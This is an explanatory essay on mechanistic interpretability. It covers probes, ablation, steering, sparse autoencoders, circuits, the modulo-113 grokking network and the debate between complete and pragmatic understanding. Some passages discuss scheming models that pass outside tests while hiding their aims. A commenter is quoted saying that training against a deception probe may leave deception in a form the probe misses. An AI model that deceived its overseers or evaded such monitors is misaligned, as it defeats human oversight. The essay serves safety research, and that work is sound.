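# How much usable knowledge can people extract from trained neural networks?

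## Trained networks, and strong and weak ways of reverse engineering them

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. Programmers write the code for these steps, but an automatic procedure called training sets most of the numbers used in them. These numbers are the network's weights, and a large language model has billions or trillions of them. People can copy, store and run the weights without knowing how they produce an answer.

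Mechanistic interpretability research works backwards from a trained network to a description that people can read and use. Researchers disagree about how far this can go. Some aim for a complete account of what a network computes, others think partial accounts are enough for many practical purposes, and sceptics expect little of use to come out. The disagreement is partly about facts, but it also arises because people use "reverse engineering" for tasks of very different scope.

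### Weights, activations and training

The basic unit of a network is the neuron. A neuron takes a list of numbers, multiplies each one by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple fixed function. A common choice, ReLU, turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive sums unchanged. The result is the neuron's activation for that input. A layer is a set of neurons that receive the same numbers, and the activations of one layer are the inputs to the next. After training, the weights stay fixed, while the activations change with the input.

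Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a list of numbers for each token in a table called the embedding. Two kinds of layer then update these lists. Attention layers use several units called attention heads to move information from one token's position to another's. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers are ordinary layers of neurons that work on one position at a time. Finally, an output matrix gives every possible answer a score, called a logit, and the highest-scoring answer is the network's best guess.

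Training starts from random weights. A program feeds the network examples, measures how wrong the outputs are as a single number, the loss, and works out for each weight whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss. It then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The program repeats this cycle thousands or millions of times, and nothing in it favours weights that a person could understand.

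Anyone who has a network's weights can compute its output on any input, but a list of numbers that reproduces a behaviour is no easier to reason about than the behaviour itself. When networks were much smaller, the computer scientist Jason Yosinski told the science magazine Nautilus that claiming any understanding would require "some understanding of these 60 million numbers".

A weight also can't be interpreted on its own, because its effect depends on the weights before and after it. Individual neurons are hard to interpret too, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting unrelated features share neurons. A feature here is a property of the input or of the computation that the network represents internally, often as a direction in activation space,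 which is a particular weighted mix of many neurons' activations.

The phrase "reverse engineering" comes from an analogy with software. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, a history of the field's vocabulary, trace the explicit definition to a 2021 report that compared the work to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. The AI company Anthropic still introduces its series of articles on the subject by asking whether transformers can become "human-understandable computer programs". But unlike a compiled program, a trained network was never written as source code, so there may be no original to recover.

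### The main tools

Five tools come up often. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses one example throughout, a language model that refuses some requests and complies with others. This example makes it easiest to see what each tool can establish.

A probe is a simple classifier trained on activations to detect one property. To study refusal, a researcher records activations at one layer while the model reads many prompts, notes which prompts it refused, and trains the probe to tell those from the rest. High accuracy means that information about refusal is present at that layer in an easily readable form, but not that the model uses it. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, point to language models that encode grammatical properties their training task didn't require. Saphra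 and Wiegreffe recount that many early probing methods appeared to extract more information from random embeddings than from trained ones. A probe's score therefore needs a baseline, which is the score of the simplest competing method on the same task.

In ablation, researchers remove or overwrite part of a network's activity and observe how the output changes. A common variant, activation patching, overwrites it with activity from another input. For example, while a model completes a sentence about Mary giving something to John, a researcher might replace the output of one attention head with what that head produced when the names were swapped. If the answer moves from "John" towards "Mary", the head contributes to the choice of name, at least on prompts like these. Its contribution is harder to measure, because, as Hu and colleagues note, later parts of a network can partly make up for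 a missing attention head, and by different amounts on different inputs. A head with a small measured effect may therefore have a large role. The opposite error, overestimating a component's role, is familiar from neuroscience. When experimenters briefly silence one song region in a zebra finch's brain, singing breaks down at once, yet it recovers after permanent damage to the same region. Much of the immediate effect occurs because the sudden silence disturbs downstream circuits.

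Steering adds a direction v to the activations h while the network runs, replacing h with h + αv, where α sets the strength. If a larger α makes the model refuse harmless requests, researchers can use v to control refusal. Joshi and colleagues warn against then claiming that the model "has a refusal variable". The direction may mix several concepts, and adding it may cause refusals through a mechanism the model does not use on its own.

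A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a second network trained to rewrite activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned list. If features share neurons, as in superposition, the neurons are the wrong units to read, and researchers use SAEs to look for better ones. Training minimises the squared difference between the original and rewritten activations, plus a penalty that grows with the total strength of the features in use. This penalty pushes the SAE to explain each input with few features. People, or other language models, then label each feature by looking at the text that activates it most. Quite different lists can score about equally well in training, so a good score does not single out one correct list.

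A circuit is a set of network parts and connections said to carry out one identifiable behaviour. The standard small example is the induction head. Given the sequence ABABA, a language model can predict B because this attention head, working with others, finds an earlier A and attends to what followed it. Researchers usually find circuits by ablating and patching parts of the network until they know which ones matter for the behaviour.

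These tools yield evidence of different strengths, which Joshi and colleagues rank using a ladder from the theory of causation. The lowest rung covers associations, such as a pattern of activity that occurs with refusal. Probes and SAE features alone provide only this kind of evidence. Ablation, patching and steering reach the second rung because they can show that changing the activity changes the refusal rate on the prompts tested. The top rung concerns single cases, such as whether the model would have refused a particular request if its activity had been different. Answering that requires assumptions about how the internal variables interact and which of them stay fixed, and the ability to intervene doesn't provide those assumptions.

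In a pilot study, the same group compared 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers with the methods behind them. Roughly half of the claims could be read as saying more than the method supports. This fraction is rough because a language model did the first sorting and people checked only 43 of the claims against the original papers. The group attributes the problem more to the field's still-developing vocabulary than to its findings. Readers still can't tell from a claim like "we found how the model does X" how much the researchers found.

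### A scale from strong to weak

It helps to sort such claims by how much of the mechanism they cover. Four levels are enough.

Level (a), the strong end, is a complete account of how a network computes its outputs. Someone with the account but not the weights could predict the network's output on any input, including its mistakes. Each step of the account must also correspond to an identifiable part of the network, so that replacing the part with the step changes nothing downstream. The residual, the share of behaviour or activity left unexplained, must be close to zero. Sharkey and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, divide reverse engineering into three steps: break the network into parts, describe what each part does, and validate the descriptions. Level (a) requires all three for the entire network. Nobody has done this for a large model. *Unboxing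 the Black Box* (2025), an overview of the field, lists scaling the techniques to the complexity of the most advanced models among the remaining challenges.

Level (b) is a faithful account of one behaviour on a stated range of inputs. An account is faithful to the degree that it matches what the network computes, rather than merely sounding plausible. The researcher names the behaviour and the range beforehand, for instance "choosing the right name in sentences of this form". The account succeeds if ablating everything outside the circuit leaves the behaviour intact, ablating the circuit destroys it, and both results hold on fresh inputs from the range. A stricter standard requires the full path from input to output. The induction head account doesn't meet it, as Saphra and Wiegreffe point out, because it omits how the model recognises ABABA as a repeating pattern and how it gets from attending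 to the earlier token to predicting B. Passing the tests also doesn't make an account the only one possible. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) found that several circuits, and several interpretations of one circuit, can meet the field's own criteria for explaining the same behaviour.

Level (c) consists of isolated facts about features that predict or change behaviour, such as "adding this direction makes the model refuse". Such a claim succeeds if its prediction holds on new inputs, or if the intervention moves the behaviour in the stated direction by roughly the stated amount. The researcher does not have to explain anything else in the network. Lewis Smith's *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024) shows how this differs from level (b). If a model has a feature that is active on Arabic text, that is evidence about how the model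 stores the information, but it does not explain how the model recognises Arabic. The feature might depend only on the alphabet, or it might be sensitive to grammar.

Level (d), the weakest, is a readout with no explanation of the mechanism. Most probes belong here. Verbalizers, which are language models trained to describe another model's activations in ordinary words, also belong here unless someone tests their descriptions by intervening on the network. A readout succeeds if it beats its baseline and is accurate on data unlike its training data, even if its users don't know where the information comes from.

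Work at a weaker level can be more useful than work at a stronger one. For example, a probe that catches dangerous requests in a deployed model may well be worth more than a complete account of a toy model. Claims at a weaker level can also have better evidence, since a carefully tested fact about one feature can be far better supported than an elegant explanation of a whole circuit.

"Strong" and "weak" are working labels here, and other writers have used them differently. The nearest earlier scale is in *The Heuristics Hypothesis*, a 2024 forum post that treats networks as large collections of simple learned rules and defines three degrees of "victory" for interpretability. Its strong victory, knowing every rule and how the rules combine, is close to level (a), and its medium victory, understanding the rules behind one class of tasks, is close to (b). Its weak victory is a full breakdown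 of the network's computation on a single input, perhaps into a thousand to a million rules. That is narrower than level (b) but much more demanding than a probe, so it does not match the weak end of the scale used here. Smith uses "strong" and "weak" for hypotheses about what networks contain. The weak hypothesis is that many features correspond to directions in activation space. The strong one, combined with the assumption that people can understand each direction in isolation, implies that a long enough catalogue of features would describe the whole model. Someone who rejects that conclusion can still attempt a complete account by other means. The field has no official terminology, and *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) lists formally stating the field's core assumptions as work still to be done.

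### A network that adds modulo 113

The best-studied case near the strong end is a small transformer that Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained on addition modulo 113 in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. The network receives two numbers a and b, each from 0 to 112, and has to output their sum c, minus 113 if the sum is 113 or more. For example, 100 + 50 gives 150, which becomes 37. This is like adding hours on a clock face with 113 hours.

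The network has one attention layer with four heads and one MLP layer with 512 neurons. Based on the dimensions in the paper, it has roughly 226,000 weights, which is very few by current standards but still far too many to read. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions. The researchers trained the network on 30% of them and kept the rest for testing.

The network soon answered every training question correctly but failed on questions it hadn't seen, so it had memorised the training answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen questions rose to nearly 100%, a delayed jump that researchers call "grokking". By then the weights had to contain some general method of adding, which the group set out to find.

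The method they found places the numbers on circles. For a whole number k, called a frequency, it assigns the angle 2πka/113 to each number a. With k = 1 the numbers are in their usual order around the circle, as on a clock, and with a larger k each step from one number to the next covers k places. The embedding stores each number as the cosine and sine of its angle, which are the coordinates of its point on the circle.

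Next the attention and MLP layers combine the two points. Writing w for 2πk/113, the school identities for sums of angles are

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

Together they turn the circle by a's angle and then by b's. Because 113 steps make a whole number of turns, 150 lands on the same point as 37, so the clock arithmetic needs no separate step.

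The output matrix then scores every candidate answer c by turning back through c's angle. The score is

cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc)

or, written out, cos(2πk(a+b−c)/113). It reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer and the backward turn cancels the forward one exactly. For a fixed c, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants, so this last step takes only multiplication by fixed weights and addition, which is what an output matrix does.

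One frequency is not enough, because it barely separates the right answer from some wrong ones. With a = 100, b = 50 and k = 1, the right answer, 37, scores 1, and the wrong answer 38 scores cos(2π × 112/113), about 0.998. The network would need very large weights to choose confidently based on so small a gap, and this training run used weight decay, which penalises large weights. Because 113 is prime, every frequency gives exactly two wrong answers a score of 0.998, but which two depends on the frequency (36 and 38 for k = 1, 29 and 45 for k = 14). Adding up the scores from several frequencies therefore widens the gap between the right answer and the wrong ones.

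The network that Nanda and colleagues took apart uses five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. For the sum 100 + 50 they give these scores:

| Frequency k | c = 37 (right) | c = 38 | c = 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.712 | 0.994 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.367 | 0.962 |
| 41 | 1 | −0.651 | 0.341 |
| 42 | 1 | −0.692 | 0.945 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.969 | −0.651 |
| Total | 5 | −1.97 | 2.59 |

The neighbour 38 was almost tied at k = 1 but is now far behind. The highest-scoring wrong answers, 53 and its mirror image 21, each get little more than half the winning total. The table weights all frequencies equally, while the real network gives each its own weight, but the principle is the same.

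None of this is visible in the raw weights. It appeared when the researchers applied a Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves of different frequencies, to the embedding table. That table has 128 values for each of the 113 numbers. After the transform, nearly everything in it was close to zero except at six frequencies, and the later layers made significant use of five of them. Much of the discovery was finding the coordinates in which the weights look simple. Mathematicians already had those coordinates for addition on a clock, but nobody knows the right ones in advance for most of what a language model does.

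### The same network at four levels

Nanda and colleagues write that they "fully reverse engineer" the algorithm, a claim at level (a). Much evidence supports it. A weighted sum of the five cosine terms accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's output scores. When they replaced 433 of the 512 neurons with simple formulas in sines and cosines of a single frequency, the loss rose by only 3% and accuracy did not change.

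The 2023 paper shows that the MLP layer outputs the right quantities, but not how its neurons produce them. The angle identities require products such as cos(wa)cos(wb), whereas a ReLU neuron only adds up its inputs and cuts off negative values. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) makes this criticism and explains the step as a kind of numerical integration. It also rejects simply listing the layer's output for every possible input, which a follow-up study did for a related network, because such a list is as long as what it describes and so doesn't compress it.

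The replacement test also needs care. The one-line program "(a + b) mod 113" gives the right answers but doesn't describe how the network computes them. And when the five cosine terms replaced the real scores, the test loss fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. Nanda and colleagues take the improvement as support for their reading, which is fair, since leftovers from memorisation should be harmful noise. But an account that performs better than the network describes a tidied version of it. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) reports a much more extreme case, from simpler networks trained on the same kind of task with many wrong labels in the data. Those networks scored 0.40% on the test, while idealised models built from wave patterns in their weights scored 95.8%. The patterns existed, but anyone who used the idealised model to predict the network's answers would have been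 wrong nearly every time. At level (a) the replacement has to match the original, so doing better counts as a mismatch. For another small transformer, *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) set an even stricter standard by turning an account into a mathematical proof of minimum accuracy and grading the account by how tight the proven bound is.

Even a perfect account of the finished weights would not explain why training arrives at them. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes how, in two-layer networks, several frequencies compete within each neuron and the starting weights determine which one wins. Some months later, *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) still treated the question as not fully answered, on the grounds that just because a network can represent addition with waves does not mean training must find that solution.

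At level (b), the 2023 result is well supported. The claim would be that on all 12,769 possible questions, this network adds by rotation at five frequencies. The embedding supplies the angles, and the output matrix reads the result from ten directions in the MLP activations, a cosine and a sine for each frequency. Ablation supports this claim. When the researchers kept only those ten directions, the loss halved. When they removed only those ten, it rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 that comes from treating all 113 answers as equally likely. The claim covers every possible input, which no study of a language model can do. However, it applies to networks trained in a particular way, since other training settings produce different algorithms for the same task, as *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) recounts.

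This knowledge was enough for the group to learn something new about training. Knowing which frequencies mattered, they went back through copies of the network saved earlier in the run and measured how well each copy did with only the five frequencies, and how badly it did on the training questions without them. For the first 1,400 passes the network memorised. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400 the rotation method formed in the weights, while the ordinary test loss stayed flat. The sudden improvement came only afterwards, as weight decay removed the memorised answers. The measures do not predict when the improvement will come, and Nanda and colleagues say that the analysis took a lot of manual work and that the measures apply only to small networks on this one task.

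A person at level (c) would know some of the same facts without the explanation that connects them. The activation of one of the 512 neurons rises and falls with frequency 42 as a and b change. A group of 44 neurons responds to frequency 14, and their connections to the output carry almost only the cosine and sine of that frequency. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output scores raises the loss considerably, while removing any other frequency does no harm. Each of these statements is true and testable, and some would let a person damage the network's addition on purpose. But a person could know all of them without knowing that the network is rotating anything, and a researcher with no reason to try a Fourier transform might collect facts about single neurons for a long time before seeing what they had in common.

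At level (d), a researcher could train a linear probe to read the answer from the MLP activations. We can predict that the probe would work almost perfectly, because the network's last step is itself a linear map from those activations to the scores. The researcher could use it to get the network's answer before the output matrix had computed it. The same would be true for a network that added by a different method, provided its last step was also linear.

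## The case for aiming at complete understanding

Researchers have worked out almost completely how the modulo-113 network works. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao (2025) argues that the field should aim to understand language models just as thoroughly. Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI writing in a personal capacity, defines the goal as fully understanding how neural networks work, which is level (a) on the scale above. Others have moved away from this goal. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who led the modulo-113 work, thinks the most ambitious version of the project is probably dead, according to Robert Wiblin's introduction to an interview with him. Gao concedes that full understanding may be impossible, but thinks the potential benefits are large enough to justify trying.

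### Why partial knowledge might fail

Gao's main argument is a comparison of two ways to find a bug in a program. A programmer can add print statements, which display the value of a variable as the program runs. Each one gives a few bits of information, and the programmer has to guess the rest. A debugger lets the programmer pause the program and inspect everything in it. Gao writes that people who switch to a debugger often find they had been making wrong assumptions without noticing.

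Testing a language model's behaviour from outside, or reading one property at a time, is like debugging a program with print statements. This works badly when two explanations predict the same behaviour. A scheming model, which behaves well only to serve some hidden aim, may pass every test that an honest model passes. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, compares testing for deceit from outside to asking people whether they are terrorists, which gives some information but is unreliable.

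The analogy assumes that the variables are already known, as they are when a programmer uses a debugger on a program already divided into named variables. Interpretability researchers have to find the variables first, and they may identify them incorrectly.

Gao's other argument is about how long a safety method will last. Someone who repairs software by changing settings until it works doesn't know why the fix worked, so they can't predict when it will fail. Suppose a company finds that adding a certain direction to a model's activations makes it refuse dangerous requests. Without knowing what the direction does, the company can't tell whether it will still work after the next round of training. Gao expects future AI systems to look very different from current ones, and thinks developers who know why a method works will at least get some warning before it fails.

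A commenter on Gao's post added a reason to distrust signals that people use without understanding them. If developers train a model until a probe for deception no longer detects any, the training may have removed the deception or changed it into a form that the probe misses. Developers can slow this down, for instance by using the probe only to choose between versions of a model and never as a training target, but the commenter expects every such signal to have a limit to its usefulness. With a full account of how the model works, developers could find the mechanism behind a fault and correct it. The commenter says only that such an account "may be more robust" to this kind of evasion, and gives no experiment.

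Still, there is good reason to expect complete understanding to have some advantage. A complete account leaves almost nothing about the network unexplained, so if training created a new hidden mechanism, the account's predictions would start to fail and its users would notice. Users of a probe could miss the change, because a probe that has stopped working looks the same as one with nothing to detect.

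Amodei's target is less demanding than Gao's. He wants a scan for AI models that has a high probability of finding lies, power-seeking and other faults. In 2025 he said Anthropic's goal was to reliably detect most model problems by 2027, and that he would bet strongly on a true "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. He also worried that AI might advance too fast for the scan to arrive in time. Such a scan could work without explaining everything, so his essay supports very ambitious interpretability research but doesn't depend on complete understanding.

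### Measuring progress towards a full account

An unattainable goal can still guide research if researchers can tell whether they are getting closer. Gao proposes two ways to measure this. For features, researchers explain when each one is active, use the explanation to predict its activations, replace the real values in the network with the predictions, and measure how much performance drops. For circuits, they use causal scrubbing, which replaces activations with ones from other inputs, chosen so that the replacement should make no difference if the explanation is right. Any loss of performance counts against the explanation.

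Every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest metrics that Gao's colleagues can think of. Gao takes this as a sign that there is plenty of room to improve, and recommends starting with weaker metrics and working up to stricter ones. Researchers also have an incentive to avoid stricter tests, because these usually leave them with less impressive results to publish.

*AlgZoo* (2026), a collection of very small networks from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), illustrates a strict standard for complete understanding. ARC treats an explanation as an estimate of the network's accuracy, derived from the weights without running examples. It then measures how surprising the explanation is, in bits. A yes-or-no check on the weights adds one bit, a less likely coincidence adds more, and any accuracy left unexplained also adds to the total. Understanding is complete when the total is no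 larger than the number of bits of optimisation used to select the network. A higher total means the explanation treats as coincidence something that training produced for a reason.

The smallest network that ARC describes in detail has 10 weights. It picks the smaller of two numbers and makes a mistake about once in 13,000 attempts. ARC's explanation needs 14 bits for the signs and sizes of the weights, 4 bits for four comparisons and about 22 bits for two pairs of quantities that agree to within one part in 2,048. The total of about 40 bits plausibly matches what training put in, so ARC counts this network as understood.

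ARC says the same, with less confidence, of a network with 32 weights. The next network its researchers studied closely has 432 weights and finds the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. They worked out that five of its 16 neurons keep track of the largest number so far, leaving out certain recent ones. They used this idea to build a 22-neuron network by hand that reaches 99%. But they could not show that the whole trained network works this way, or derive its accuracy. ARC would consider it a major breakthrough just to match the accuracy estimate that comes from running the network on random examples with the same amount of computing.

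The modulo-113 network is hundreds of times larger than the 432-weight network, so size alone isn't the obstacle. One short description covers nearly all of the larger network's weights because they follow the symmetry of clock arithmetic. Nobody has found such a description for the 432-weight network.

### From 26 attention heads to a few channels

Gao's main evidence of progress is a comparison between two studies of language models. The earlier one, *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), looked for the circuit that GPT-2 small uses to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. GPT-2 small gives the right name a higher probability than the wrong one in 99.3% of such sentences.

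A simple rule solves the task: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other. The group traced the model's answer backwards, replacing the signal along one path at a time with the signal from a sentence with three unrelated names. They found attention heads for each part of the rule. Some heads detect that "John" has occurred before and pass on its position. Others use this to direct the remaining heads' attention away from "John", so that those heads attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. Including helpers, the circuit has 26 of the model's 144 heads, in seven classes. Two of the heads make the right answer less likely, and eight mostly do the copying only when the usual heads are removed.

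The circuit kept 87% of the model's preference for the right name when the group ablated everything outside it except the MLP layers. But it failed a harder test, which checks whether removing the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model does about the same damage, as it should if the circuit is complete. The damage was similar for random sets of heads, but a search for the worst sets found gaps as large as 87% of the model's original preference. The group also didn't explain the MLP layers, which the model needs for the task.

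The knowledge was still good enough to predict a weakness. If the model relies on spotting the repeated name, repeating the other name too should confuse it. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" made GPT-2 small choose the wrong name 23% of the time, up from under 1%. Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have found this weakness without knowing the circuit.

The later study, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), is by Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI. They reasoned that circuits are tangled partly because nothing in training discourages tangling. They trained transformers on Python code and, after every update, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, leaving only about one weight in a thousand nonzero in the sparsest models. With so few connections per neuron, a model can't easily spread a concept over many places or use one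 neuron in many unrelated computations.

The team then wrote 20 small tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a piece of code. For each task, an automatic procedure pruned the model to the smallest circuit that still performed well, fixing every other part at its average activation. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from an ordinary, dense model with the same overall loss. The model performed much worse on a task when only that task's circuit was deleted.

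Three of these circuits took about a researcher-day each to interpret. The clearest uses only nine connections to pick the closing quotation mark, single or double, that matches the one that opened a string. In the first layer, one neuron becomes active on any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where that signal selects the matching mark.

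Another circuit determines whether a Python list needs one closing bracket or two. An attention head detects opening brackets and averages this signal over all the text so far, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a list within a list. This method is unreliable because the average falls as the text gets longer. Two opening brackets give an average of 0.2 in 10 tokens, but 0.05 in 40. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would fail on long nested lists, and it did, even with no part of it pruned away. Dense models of similar ability failed in the same way. Correctly predicting the full model's mistakes on new inputs is stronger evidence than a small circuit diagram.

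Gao notes that each of GPT-2 small's heads has 64 channels, which are the individual numbers a head works with. The 26 heads therefore contain 1,664 channels, while the sparse models use about half a dozen channels and neurons for behaviours of "roughly similar complexity". The newer circuits also passed a stricter test. Wang and colleagues replaced the ablated heads' activity with averages from similar sentences, which preserve whatever those sentences have in common. Gao and colleagues used averages over all the training data, which don't preserve that shared information.

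Even so, the comparison somewhat overstates the new method's advantage. The team chose the three circuits because they looked simple, and the bracket explanation covers six channels but omits a further 11 attention channels and 48 neurons in the circuit. The tasks and training data also differ. The 16-fold figure is fairer because it compares models with the same tasks and the same loss.

That figure depends on pruning, which can be misleading. Jacob Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, trained small sparse models on children's stories and largely reproduced the smaller circuits. Drori then used pruning to look for a circuit that performs an absurd task, following a sentence about a boy with "is" and one about a girl with "when". Pruning found a circuit with more than 95% accuracy and only about 30 nodes, compared with about 10 for the sensible task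 of choosing "he" or "she".

In another test the model had to continue sentences like "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" with "him". Drori pruned using only sentences in which the two people were of opposite sex. Many of the resulting circuits followed the rule "choose the opposite sex to the second person", which fails when both are boys or both are girls. The full model was right on 81% of these same-sex sentences, so it can't have been using that rule. Drori deleted activity outright, whereas Gao and colleagues replaced it with averages, and suspects that this made the problem worse. The result is a criticism of the pruning and doesn't settle whether sparse training is a good idea. It fits Gao's expectation that researchers will find flaws in their metrics as they improve on them, but it also means that a smaller circuit isn't by itself evidence of better understanding.

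### Carrying the method over to existing models

A more basic limitation of the sparse models is that Gao and colleagues trained them from scratch to be readable, so explaining one does not yet explain any model that people use. Training and running them takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as a dense model of the same ability. The team hasn't managed to scale them beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable, and doesn't expect such models ever to match the most capable ones.

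Gao answers that a readable copy of GPT-1, OpenAI's first model in the GPT series, would teach researchers how to build a readable GPT-2, and so on. This works if networks of different sizes and kinds reuse the same mechanisms. The bracket error shared by sparse and dense models is slight evidence that they do.

The same team tried a more direct route by training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate each model's activations into the other's at every layer. In the sparse model, they changed the channel for the type of quotation mark from double to single. When they translated this change into the dense model, its probability of closing the string with a single mark rose steeply. A similar experiment with colons and line breaks had a weaker effect. These level (c) results show that the two models share a variable, but the dense model could still compute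 it by a different circuit.

Draye, Lei and colleagues (*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, 2025) made existing models sparser after training. They fine-tuned GPT-2 and the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo so that each token draws on as few earlier tokens as possible, while keeping the loss close to its original value. GPT-2 kept 0.22% of its attention connections and OLMo 0.44%. The loss rose slightly, from 3.48 to about 3.50 for GPT-2 and from 2.25 to about 2.29 for OLMo. On the tasks tested, circuits needed up to four times fewer heads and up to a hundred times fewer connections between parts. OLMo has far more nonzero weights than the sparse models of Gao and colleagues, and a company could deploy the sparser version in place of the original. But the MLP layers stay as dense as before, and the circuits belong to the fine-tuned model, which may not work the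 way the original did.

A third approach leaves the model alone and looks for a simpler way to divide up its weights. There is a need for one, since *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that many single weights in sparse models have an explanation of their own, while the same isn't true of dense models. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write each weight matrix W as a sum of simple pieces:

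W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each piece responds to one direction, v, in the incoming activations and writes to one direction, u, in the output. There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, which allows for superposition. Training looks for pieces such that the model needs only a few of them for any one input. The others must be removable, wholly or partly and in any combination, without changing the model's output. To enforce this, a second procedure searches for the combination whose removal changes the output most.

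This search guards against the kind of failure that Drori found. One of the method's developers replied to Drori that if a researcher is free to choose many parts of a network to delete, the effects of the deletions can cancel out and produce almost any result. Letting an adversary choose the deletions makes that much harder.

Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They traced how it closes brackets and chooses between "his" and "her", and used what they learned to rewrite by hand a part of the model that predicts emotions. Of the attempts so far, this comes closest to what Gao wants, because it describes the weights of a model that nobody trained to be readable. But the model is only about half the size of GPT-2 small. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that plain neurons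 give circuits as sparse as SAE features do. If they are right, the search for better units may be partly unnecessary.

### Can anyone hold a whole network in mind?

A commenter on Gao's post asked what full understanding would mean. If it means that a person can answer any question about an AI system without handing the question to another system, the commenter considers it unattainable, because the world is very detailed, AI systems absorb much of that detail, and a human mind can't contain it. Amodei reports that Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model from 2024, and he thinks that even a small model may have a billion or more concepts.

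Perhaps the person only needs to be able to answer any one question, given plenty of time to look up the details. The commenter replies that being certain of even one answer requires examining the whole network. For example, to be certain that a model never inserts a security flaw into code on purpose, someone has to find the circuit that writes safe code and also show that no other part of the network takes over on some unusual input.

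That leaves good heuristic arguments, which fall short of proof but might still be much more reliable than a probe. The commenter used to be more hopeful about these, but became less so because of self-repair (the use of backup parts) and attention heads that make the right answer less likely, both of which occur in the 2022 circuit. The commenter also thinks that settling for heuristic arguments is much the same as aiming for partial understanding.

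The first part of this objection is valid for large language models, and Gao's post does not answer it. But it matters less than it may appear, because nobody holds all of a large computer program in mind either. Programmers can trust one module of a program because its interface limits how the rest of the program can affect it. If networks have modules like that, or if training can create them, a person could check one module without reading the rest of the network.

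Sparse weights help here. The four main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network. The circuit uses nine of them, and a patient person could examine the other 32. For the bracket circuit the number is about 1,500, and Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could trace it without already knowing the task. When Gao announced the paper on the AI Alignment Forum, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method would scale to a model's high-level goals and principles, which presumably involve far more than a few neurons. Gao and colleagues suggest that automated analysis might handle circuits of that size, but they acknowledge that capable models may do some things in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description".

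Another option is to drop the requirement that a person understand the network. ARC is looking for algorithms that derive facts about a network from its weights, without anyone needing to follow the derivation. It describes this approach as ambitious and mechanistic, but perhaps not as interpretability. If it worked, it could account for hidden structure, at least by producing reliable estimates. It would not give Gao's programmer a debugger, because a debugger exposes the programmer's own wrong assumptions.

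The objection that the ambitious project ends up being the same as the partial one is weaker. The two may use the same tools, but they stop at different points. Someone building a detector for dangerous requests is finished once it works well enough. By Gao's metrics, a circuit with an unexplained residual is unfinished even if it is already useful, so the researcher keeps looking for what is missing. Wang and colleagues did this when they searched for the sets of heads that would make their own circuit look worst.

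The commenter also disagrees with Gao less than it first seems. The commenter likes most of the research Gao describes, wants it to continue alongside other approaches, and agrees that much of it is more likely to apply to very different future systems. But the commenter objects to justifying it by how good it would be to have something that is probably impossible.

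## The case for working with partial understanding

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) makes the fullest argument for working with partial understanding. It explains why the company's interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda, stopped trying to reverse engineer whole networks. The team's main aim is to help artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, turn out well. The team calls the pursuit of complete understanding one bet among several, and argues that an additional researcher would probably do more good by working on safety problems in current models. It doesn't claim that complete understanding is impossible or that everyone should stop pursuing it.

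The team reviewed several years of research and found real successes. Researchers had discovered that language models sometimes plan ahead, had extracted goals that colleagues had hidden in a model as a test, and had explained some worrying behaviour in released models. They did all this with highly incomplete knowledge of the models. They were still far from being able to explain a model fully, and newer models made this harder. A current model may write pages of reasoning, choose each word partly at random and call other software before it acts, so a single decision can depend on thousands of passes through the network.

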